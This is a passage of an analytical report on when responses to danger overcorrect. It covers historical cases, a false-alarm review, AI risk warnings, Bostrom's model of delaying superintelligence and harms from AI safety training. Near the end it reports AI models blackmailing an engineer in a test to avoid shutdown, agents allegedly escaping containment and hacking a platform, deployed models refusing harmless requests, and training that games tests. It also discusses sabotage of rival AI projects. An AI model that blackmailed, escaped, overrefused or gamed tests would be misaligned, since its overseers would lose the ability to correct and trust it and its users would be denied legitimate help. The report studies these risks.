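The other features did not reliably go with overcorrection. An earlier agenda made American officials less likely to question the intelligence on Iraq, but the hope of preventing communist revolutions was also one reason that better crops got funding. Most of the responses harmed some people who had no say in them. Even the ozone treaty did, by raising the price of asthma inhalers. The responses differed far more in how large this harm was than in whether it occurred. Only the swine flu response clearly relied heavily on a single theory.

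Shocking events can lead to good or bad responses, although some people blame overcorrection on shocks that frighten the public into demanding too much. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed policy on various technologies, includes both the Fukushima accident and the discovery of the ozone hole. A shocking event can also lead to action against a different danger. The list links mad cow disease to European opposition to genetically modified crops, although the disease had little to do with them.

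### Different responses to the same danger

Comparing responses to the same danger is fairer, because the danger cannot then explain the difference. India used force to reduce births, while health workers in Matlab offered a choice of contraceptives. In 1976 the United States promised swine flu vaccine to everyone, while Britain planned to vaccinate only high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile. Denmark reopened its schools for younger children after about a month, while many American districts taught remotely for most of a year.

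The gentler response in each pair left officials free to do more later, so a very large first commitment may be another feature of overcorrection. The ozone negotiators started with a partial cut, and governments moved to a full ban as the evidence grew. But starting small is dangerous when a threat grows quickly, as England's late first lockdown showed.

### Early action and accurate forecasts

Governments can act before the science is settled without overcorrecting, as they did with the ozone treaty. They signed it before researchers had conclusive proof of what was causing the Antarctic hole, and after official estimates of future ozone loss had swung widely. The negotiators may have been lucky that the theory was right. But if it had been wrong, the main loss would have been money, and they could have relaxed the limits at the next review.

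Most of the overcorrections came late. India's campaign of forced sterilization began about 25 years after the census forecast, when harvests had already risen steeply. China adopted the one-child limit after fertility had halved. Germany decided to close its reactors before its coal plants, although researchers had already published estimates of deaths from coal. Swine flu is the only one of the eight cases in which officials overcorrected mainly because they acted early, and even then they could have ordered the vaccine without promising to use it.

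Countries can overcorrect even when a forecast is accurate. India overcorrected although its population grew even larger than its census chief had forecast. He was wrong about how much food farmers could grow. The danger from COVID-19 was real, but that did not justify keeping primary schools closed where infections were low. An inaccurate forecast can also lead to a useful response. Fear of famines that never came helped to fund crops that saved many infants.

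Accuracy still matters, since the United States would probably not have invaded Iraq, or built so many missiles so quickly, if it had known what weapons its opponents had. But a forecast of danger gives only two terms in the decision rule, the probability of the disaster (p) and the loss it would cause (L). Officials can estimate both correctly and still choose a measure that does little good or great harm.

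### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Opponents of precautionary regulation have published long lists of health and environmental scares that they say came to nothing. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner checked these claims in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). A later chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describes the method and results in more detail.

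They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they relied first on international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and read the journals themselves only if neither had reviewed the subject.

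The counts below come from the verdicts in their list of cases.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The measure involved a risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
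| Regulators acted on a false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

Besides swine flu, the false alarms were a 1977 US rule requiring a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and the US government's long reluctance to allow food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions.

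Their count of four false alarms depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If all of those proved to be false alarms, the total would be 36, or 41% of the list instead of 5%. In another 32 cases they reached a clear verdict on whether the risk existed, and one in eight of those was a false alarm.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the original study had also labeled many uncertain risks "real" without showing that they had harmed anyone or could do so. For example, he said the researchers had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and had treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Some of the 28 risks classed as real could therefore be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but are confident that the number of false alarms is small.

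A more important limit is that they counted only responses to risks that did not exist. Their definition of a false alarm excludes responses that go much too far against a real danger, so even the longest school closures would not have counted, because COVID-19 was a real danger. The review is therefore fairly good evidence that few of the best-known complaints about regulation involve imaginary risks, but it is almost no evidence of how often governments overcorrect. It also can't give the overall rate of false alarms, because the 88 cases are a list of accusations, not a sample of regulations.

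Two cases are a poor fit for Hansen and Tickner's further suggestion that officials can discover excessive regulation quickly and that it affects relatively few people. In their own example, food irradiation, American regulators withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiated spices until 1983. China's one-child limit lasted 35 years and affected hundreds of millions of people.

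The regulation of nitrites in the United States is a good example of how to handle a risk trade-off. Meat producers add nitrites to bacon and ham to prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer. Regulators decided against a ban, and in 1978 they required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of these chemicals, and producers had kept the protection against botulism.

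### Moshe Maor on why governments overreact

In *Policy overreaction* (2012), the political scientist Moshe Maor tried to explain why governments respond too strongly. He started from the finding in psychology that many people are overconfident and trust their intuitions too much. He distinguished overreactions in which officials overestimate the information they have from those in which they estimate it accurately. India's campaign shows why accurate information is not enough to prevent an overreaction.

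Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argued that leaders may also overreact deliberately, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. This could help explain why Germany's government, amid large protests, returned within three months of Fukushima to its earlier deadline for closing reactors. The argument fits the swine flu program less well, because President Ford's aides had warned him that the program could only hurt him politically.

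In *Towards a theory of policy bubbles* (2025), Maor examined overreactions that last because they reinforce themselves. Supporters of a policy can keep it going by gaining control of institutions or the information that reaches the public. China's birth-planning agency closely fits this pattern, because it rejected unwelcome census results and publicized a doubtful count of births prevented. Reviewing a policy at a set point would be of little use if the agency that benefits from the policy also controls the evidence.

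Daugbjerg and McConnell, in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, objected that this research pays too little attention to politics. A measure that is excessive for the stated problem may suit a leader's political problem well. Maor's work on deliberate overreaction partly answers this objection, but it offers mainly concepts and explanations, not counts of how often overreaction happens. In *Disproportionate policy response*, Maor acknowledged that the subject is hard to study because the counterfactual, a proportionate response, is problematic.

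The word "proportionate" gives little guidance in law either. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* notes that only some versions of the principle require proportionate measures.

### Harm from acting too late

Acting too late can do at least as much harm as going too far. In most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, governments were warned and failed to act. In 1898, British factory inspectors reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. That year, Julian Peto and colleagues projected that about 250,000 men in western Europe would die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, over the next 35 years. Most of these men had breathed the dust decades after the first warnings.

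American health experts warned about lead in gasoline in the 1920s, soon after companies began adding it. The United States did not fully ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to leaded gasoline had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Some of this harm would have occurred even if the country had responded promptly, but the delay of several decades made it much larger.

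These examples do not show that late action is more common, because the agency's editors set out to collect missed warnings. They also asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. No one has counted both kinds of error in a representative sample of warnings.

Officials' incentives differ from one danger to another. Hansen and Tickner write that agencies are often slow because admitting that a danger exists creates pressure to do something about it, and the affected industry may fight back. Asbestos and leaded gasoline had powerful industries behind them. Officials who faced swine flu or the year 2000 bug had more reason to fear blame for doing too little, and no industry wanted a pandemic or a computer failure. However, in *Emotion-driven negative policy bubbles*, Maor linked fear and other negative emotions to persistent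 underreaction by governments.

A government can underreact and overreact in the same crisis. Britain locked down too late in March 2020 and gave too little thought to the children it kept out of school. Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete assessments*, argue that reviewers of the pandemic have looked mainly for underreaction. They examined 25 articles about Britain, Canada and the United States from three series in The BMJ, a medical journal. Sentences about harm from pandemic measures made up 346 of some 54,000 words, or about 0.6%, and no article weighed the measures' harms against their benefits. Counting words is a crude test, since many of the articles were about other subjects, such as sharing vaccines with poorer countries. But the result supports their point that an inquiry will rarely find overreaction if it examines only whether a government did enough.

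Bavli and colleagues define an overreaction as a policy whose net cost exceeds its benefit. By that test, a sensible precaution counts as an overreaction whenever the disaster doesn't happen. This report's definition of overcorrection depends instead on what officials knew at the time.

### Famous cases and hindsight

The eleven cases are well known, so the sample probably underrepresents successful responses, as well as coercive measures that worked without causing a scandal. People write books about forced sterilization and failed wars, but seldom about modest precautions that prevented small harms. With only three successes to compare, one more could change the results. For example, adding a successful response with no review point would raise the chance figure for that feature from 2% to about 7%.

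The cases are not independent. The Ford Foundation worked on both crops and population control. China and India both acted on fears of overpopulation that spread through the same international networks, so their coercive population programs provide less evidence against coercion than two independent cases would.

Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known 19th-century war and told some of them how it had turned out. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) found a similar bias in how people judge decisions. Participants rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse if the patient had died, although the doctor knew the same facts in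 both versions.

This bias probably inflates the marks for ignored trade-offs, because a harm looks easier to foresee once it has happened. It should affect those for proxy targets less, since officials wrote down their quotas at the time. A better test would include every major forecast in one field, including the forgotten ones, and ask people who did not know the outcomes to judge each response from documents written beforehand.

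### The features that survive

The evidence supports six features, some as causes of overcorrection and others as reasons it did more harm:

- The lack of a working review point has moderate support as a cause. It separates the two groups best, and officials in several cases carried on after contrary evidence arrived. The review must also be independent of whoever benefits from the policy.
- An ignored risk trade-off has weak to moderate support. It was present in six of the eight overcorrections, but also in the spread of the new crops, and hindsight makes it easy to see.
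- Coercion and irreversible steps have strong support as reasons that mistakes did more harm, but only weak support as causes of overcorrection.
- Proxy targets have strong support within the Indian and Chinese programs, where they rewarded officials for harmful results. There is little evidence about them elsewhere.
- A large first commitment has only tentative support. The idea came from comparing these same cases, so they cannot also serve as a test of it, and starting small can cost many lives when a danger grows quickly.

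## AI risk warnings and the harms attributed to acting on them

People who warn about AI mostly fear that AI systems more capable than humans could escape human control and kill everyone, or that people could use AI to cause mass death, for example by designing a biological weapon. Neither has happened, so it is too early to say whether these forecasts are sound.

Some of the people who make this forecast build AI themselves. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, according to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,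 consider extinction almost certain if companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) before they know how to control it.

In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, warned the UN Security Council that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Four advocacy groups sued the leading AI companies that November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked another company's platform in July and that OpenAI did not find out for days. Such incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their current systems, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to kill everyone,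 or would succeed.

People have acted on the forecast since about 2010. The table separates the harm that has occurred from the harm that critics predict.

| Response or event | Harm so far | Harm that critics predict |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2010–2021 | Probably a faster race, by an unknown amount | Too little time to make AI safe |
| Training with human feedback, from 2017 | Probably more investment in AI | Too little time to make AI safe |
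| American chip export controls, from 2022 | Lost sales, and slower work at some Chinese companies | A Chinese chip industry beyond outside influence |
| Calls for a pause or for licensing, from 2023 | None clearly shown | Discredited warnings, secret projects, power in few hands |
| Proposals for preventive sabotage, 2025 | None known | War |
| Attack on Sam Altman's home, April 2026 | Fire damage, no injuries | More violence |
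| Bengio's call to leave the AI companies, October 2026 | None shown | Companies with fewer cautious employees |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Commercial cost | A lead for less careful rivals |

### Companies founded out of concern about AI

Fear of AI helped create three of the companies now racing to build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for this century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others launched OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

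In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic was meant to reduce the risk from the whole industry by adopting careful practices that competitors would feel pressure to copy. He concedes that this works best for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The best evidence of acceleration is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google had built similar chatbots but had not released them widely. It treated ChatGPT as an emergency and offered the public its own chatbot within months. But Google researchers had published the design behind these systems in 2017, and chips were getting better every year, so somebody would probably have started the race before long. Nobody has reliably estimated how much the three companies sped up AI development.

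Even if founding the three companies sped up AI a great deal, it backfired only if the danger is now greater than it would have been had other companies built the same systems later, perhaps with less research on safety. The blog post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* calls their founding the most infamous example of safety work speeding up AI. Its author still gives a 60% chance that safety work has done more good than harm so far, but has little confidence in that number.

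### Safety research that made AI more useful

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed how to train an AI system on human judgments. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. The researchers hoped the method would help AI do what people want.

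It also made AI much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, argued in 2023 that it had still been worth developing, partly because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. If he is right, which is plausible, the method would still have accelerated AI development, but by less.

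*Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire in AI safety, reproduces a broader objection from the AI researcher Wei Dai. He argues that executives will hold back a model with a problem they can see, such as rude or dangerous answers. If safety researchers fix that problem, the company releases the model sooner, leaving less time to solve problems that executives don't notice or understand. Fixing the visible problem would backfire only if there are serious hidden problems that extra time would solve; if the visible problems are the dangerous ones, fixing them is good.

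### Chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. American officials justified the rules mainly by citing China's military and its human rights abuses, so fear of losing control of AI was not the main motive, but many people who have that fear support the rules. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while the two countries negotiate on safety.

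Critics say the controls drove China to make its own chips and will eventually leave the United States with no influence over those chips. China had made chips a national priority by 2015, well before the controls, but it has spent heavily since, including on a state fund of about $47 billion in 2024. The controls also had some of their intended effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Judging from that figure whether the controls worked would require an estimate of what the gap would have been without them.

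American restrictions on chip exports may also make an AI safety treaty harder to reach. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) describes the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to one study she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China's leaders could see a safety treaty the same way if the United States offered it while withholding chips.

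### Pauses, licenses and concentrated power

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Thousands of people signed it, including Musk, but no major company paused. Musk announced his own AI company that July. There is no good evidence that the letter did harm. It could have made later warnings less credible, but three years later *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported that strong measures still had broad scientific support.

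In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Licensing would probably favor companies that could afford to comply. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in a 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes* that some people worried about AI see an advantage in having only a few developers, because they are easier to coordinate and regulate. But she said that if those few succeed, a very small group will hold an extremely powerful technology, and that such concentration has usually ended badly.

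Rob Wiblin pointed out in an interview that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose that licensing would cut that chance by a tenth but add one percentage point to the chance that a small group seizes permanent power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Licensing would then remove five points of risk and add one for someone who starts at 50%, but remove only a hundredth of a point and add one for someone who starts at 0.1%. These two people would disagree about licensing because their starting estimates differ, even if they agreed about its effects.

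### Proposals for sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power would be able to sabotage its rivals' AI projects, and the threat would deter each of them from racing alone to superintelligence. The idea adapts nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate.

There is no public record of a government attacking a rival's AI project for this reason, so this harm is only predicted, but it could be the worst on the list. A government would have to judge how close a rival was to superintelligence, and much of the evidence would be software, which is easier to hide than missiles. American analysts badly overestimated Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons, and a frightened government would have the same reasons to assume the worst about a data center. Sabotage could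 also start a war between nuclear powers, a very serious harm to risk for a delay of unknown length.

### Violence and polarization

On April 10, 2026, a firebomb set fire to a gate at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Authorities allege that a 20-year-old Texas man threw it and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that nobody was injured and that the man faces a charge of attempted murder. Federal prosecutors also allege that he traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

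Court documents say the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home had written about "our impending extinction", so that forecast may well have influenced the choice of target. It is harder to say whether it caused the violence. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a July hearing, before the case had reached trial. One attack cannot show how often such warnings lead to violence, but people who issue them have good reason to condemn it clearly.

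Warnings have also been used for political attacks. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI might kill everyone, opponents called Coxon a Democratic operative, though Marcus says they had no real evidence. But views on AI did not divide neatly by party. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, a prominent regulator under President Biden, both said that month that existing laws could deal with many dangers from AI.

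### Bengio's call to leave

In an October 2026 open letter to AI researchers, Bengio argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and that people who put safety first should leave. He acknowledged a real reason to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He has an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff.

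If cautious employees left AI companies, the companies might replace them with less cautious ones. How much that would matter depends on how much influence the cautious employees have. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, which suggests that influence from inside is limited. But Amodei says that competitors copy good practices when they lose recruits over them. If so, the threat of leaving could be more useful than a mass departure, because a company has no reason to bargain with people who have already left. Nobody has yet measured the effect of the call to leave.

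### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

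The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected less benefit from the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The estimate is small because, in the model, Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and the company can use much of what it learns.

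Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could still help even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. But the estimate shows that the length of a training pause is a poor measure of how much time a company has gained. Lifland expected more from a rule barring companies from using a new model for AI research for a set period. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying would postpone it by about two weeks if it remained in force throughout.

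The known harm from the delay is commercial. Rivals could overtake Anthropic, and if they are less careful, the delay could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. But six weeks is too short to make that likely, and Anthropic can resume training whenever it chooses.

### Critics of the warnings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly and regulators limit dangerous uses, which would give people time to keep control. If they are right, measures designed to contain a superintelligence would make things worse, for example by increasing inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient enough to absorb many kinds of accidents and attacks.

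Resilience is valuable under almost any forecast. The weak point in the argument for it is the assumption that danger comes mainly from how widely people use AI rather than from its development. In the 2026 incidents, agents allegedly broke out of a company's own systems, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who rejects forecasts of human extinction from AI, warned in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic. He gave the missile gap and the invasion of Iraq as examples. Both support his warning, but neither helps estimate how likely an AI disaster is.

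Michael Lind compares fear of AI extinction to panic over Covid and opposes a comprehensive new law. He sees AI as a tool whose uses in medicine, commerce and war should each have their own rules. This approach works well for a faulty medical device, but it is less clear which existing agency would be responsible for a general-purpose system that escapes from its developer before anyone has sold it.

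Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, accepts that AI has serious risks but thinks talk of extinction has made them worse. He argues that each dramatic warning makes the technology sound more powerful, which attracts investors and concentrates power in the companies that people fear. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is some evidence for this. But investors also had products and revenue to consider, and Marcus doesn't estimate how much money would have gone to AI without the warnings.

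### Supporters who doubt that they are helping

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who work on AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who directed much of the early funding for the field, said in 2025 that the odds of his work doing good rather than harm were probably worse than 51 to 49. Alignment research might fail but make people feel safe, for instance. It might also succeed in reducing the risk that AI takes over, but increase the risk of dictatorship by helping a would-be dictator control AI more reliably.

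Karnofsky still thinks the work is worth doing. His doubt is a reason to prefer measures that are useful under several forecasts, such as better security against theft, and to look for early signs of harm. Doing nothing also has risks, so his doubt does not justify it.

Advocates of a halt think that waiting for better evidence is the greater danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear warning may never come, because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. It adds that governments often respond badly to shocks, citing Covid and Iraq. Yet it also suggests that politicians who had prepared could use a minor AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence, much as some American officials used the September 11 attacks. Preparation makes sense, but it can also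 make officials less careful about the evidence, as happened with Iraq.

### Bostrom's model of the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned about superintelligence, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that delaying it can also be deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

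His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching at once therefore increases average life expectancy if:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

The launch is worth it if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that people would live 1,400 years after a successful launch. If success gave them only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

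Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to wait, in years, is:

**t = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p₀ is the risk if the launch happened today, m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and s is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table applies the formula to three levels of risk.

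| Risk today | Best wait if the risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if the risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

People have about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting for the launch, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety research reduces the risk by enough to outweigh that. If the risk that the launch kills everyone falls by 10% a year, then under the model, launching becomes the better choice once that risk is down to about 19%.

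Bostrom also considered people who value later years less, who are averse to risk, or who learn from safety tests. In many of these cases, the best plan was to develop the technology quickly and then pause before using it widely, for months or a few years during which researchers could study the actual system. But a company can pause alone only for as long as its lead lasts, which Bostrom puts at a few months.

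### The reply that extinction is permanent

The strongest objection to the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and nobody could correct the mistake. If future people count even a little, a small reduction in the risk can justify a long delay. Bostrom made that argument himself in 2003. In the comments on the paper, he said he would not claim the narrower view is correct, and he left the wider analysis for later work.

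The model also treats killing 97% of people for certain and giving the survivors 1,400 years of life as equivalent to a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important, such as whether people agreed to the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the paper's support for faster development abhorrent.

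A supporter of Bostrom can reply that death is permanent too, and that the people who die during a delay did not agree to it either. That is true, but a society that has waited too long can still change course, which is impossible after extinction. The model is therefore useful mainly as a reminder that delay harms people, and it doesn't determine how long to wait.

### Testing a temporary halt

If the United States and China banned the training of models more capable than today's for one year, companies could still use existing models and do other research. Bostrom's figures give a rough upper limit on the lives lost. About 62 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die in a year, and the upper limit assumes that superintelligence would have saved all of them and that the ban delayed it by the full year. Even then, the ban would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced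 the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would need the ban to remove only 7.5% of that risk. Someone who puts it at 1% would need the ban to remove 75%, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the ban. Counting future generations would lower this threshold, and counting economic losses would raise it.

These figures assume that the halt works. The features that went with overcorrection, or made it more harmful, suggest how it could go wrong.

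The halt should end automatically after a year unless both governments renew it, because otherwise it could become permanent by default. They should also write down in advance what evidence would justify renewal, which is hard because no test can yet show that a very capable model is safe. An independent body should judge the evidence, since AI companies profit from ending a halt and the agency that enforces it might benefit from keeping it.

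Bostrom lists 14 ways that a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. For example, work could move to military projects or less careful countries, or better chips could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden once it ended. A government that ignored these risks could not later claim that the harms were unforeseeable. Extending the pause to military projects would address one of the risks but make an agreement harder to reach.

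A domestic AI ban would mostly coerce a few rich companies that can defend themselves in court, which is very different from forcing people to have surgery. The serious danger is the use of force against a country that refuses to join a treaty. Inspections are a better way to enforce one, and Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare.

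Governments could lift the halt at any time, which counts strongly in its favor, but some of its consequences would be permanent, including deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

The proposal's clearest weakness is that it targets large training runs, which officials can count, when the aim is to gain time before dangerous systems exist. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic suggests that stopping the runs while other research continues would delay those systems very little. A one-year halt would probably cause a proportionally longer delay, because companies would eventually run out of progress they could make without new models, but nobody has shown how much longer. A limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research would serve the aim of gaining time more directly.

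A halt in both the United States and China would be a very large first step. Governments could begin with waiting periods, outside inspectors and a shorter halt to test whether verification works. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. If he is right, starting small could do as much harm as the delay before England's first lockdown.

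The halt described here would be a poor choice, even for someone who takes the forecast seriously, because it restricts the wrong thing. A halt that also limited research, covered military work and expired unless renewed would be much easier to defend. Whether its benefits would outweigh its harms depends mainly on the probability of disaster, which people disagree about most.

### Where the comparison with history fails

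Every country in the earlier cases survived its mistakes and could learn from them, but nobody could learn from human extinction afterward. No historical record could contain one either, so the failure of past forecasts of doom is weak evidence against warnings of extinction from AI. It is still a fair reason to be suspicious of confident dates and vivid scenarios.

AI risk also has no equivalent of the chlorine measurements that confirmed the danger to the ozone layer. Researchers can count incidents and test how current models behave, but they can't directly measure whether a future system would turn against people. Setting a date to review a policy is therefore less useful, because the evidence available by then may not settle the question.

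Unlike population forecasters, AI companies sell what they warn about. They could exaggerate the technology's power to attract investors or play down its dangers to avoid regulation, so both their warnings and their reassurances are hard to take at face value.

Finally, halting AI development could give up far more than most earlier precautions did. CFCs and nuclear power had substitutes, though some were harmful, but a technology that cured most diseases would have no obvious substitute. The historical cases are much more useful for judging how a response might fail than for estimating how much is at stake.

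## When safety training or testing of AI models does harm

AI developers also try to reduce risk directly by training models to behave well and testing whether they do. This work can have side effects too, but researchers can study them with controlled experiments, which was not possible for the invasion of Iraq.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of numbers inside a computer program until it predicts the next word well across a huge amount of text. The resulting model can continue any kind of text, including a story about an AI that lies to its makers. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by first training it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and developers adjust its numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training uses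 the same methods to encourage honesty and the refusal of dangerous requests. Developers also give models written instructions and put filters in front of them, neither of which changes the model itself.

Developers can reward a model only for what they can score, and the score is a proxy target, like the count of operations in India. A model can learn to score well on a test without learning to behave well elsewhere. The table lists the harms that could result and where researchers have found them.

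| Possible harm | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|
| Training for a test makes the test less informative | A deployed model |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Deployed models |
| Too much confidence in safety tests | Weak tests of deployed models, but no known damage |
| Stories about bad AI make a model behave badly | Mainly small research models |
| Safety instructions make behavior worse | Simulated conversations in one older model |

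### Training for the test

In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. Researchers first wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. Misbehavior on three tests, including the blackmail scenario, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data it fell to about 1%.

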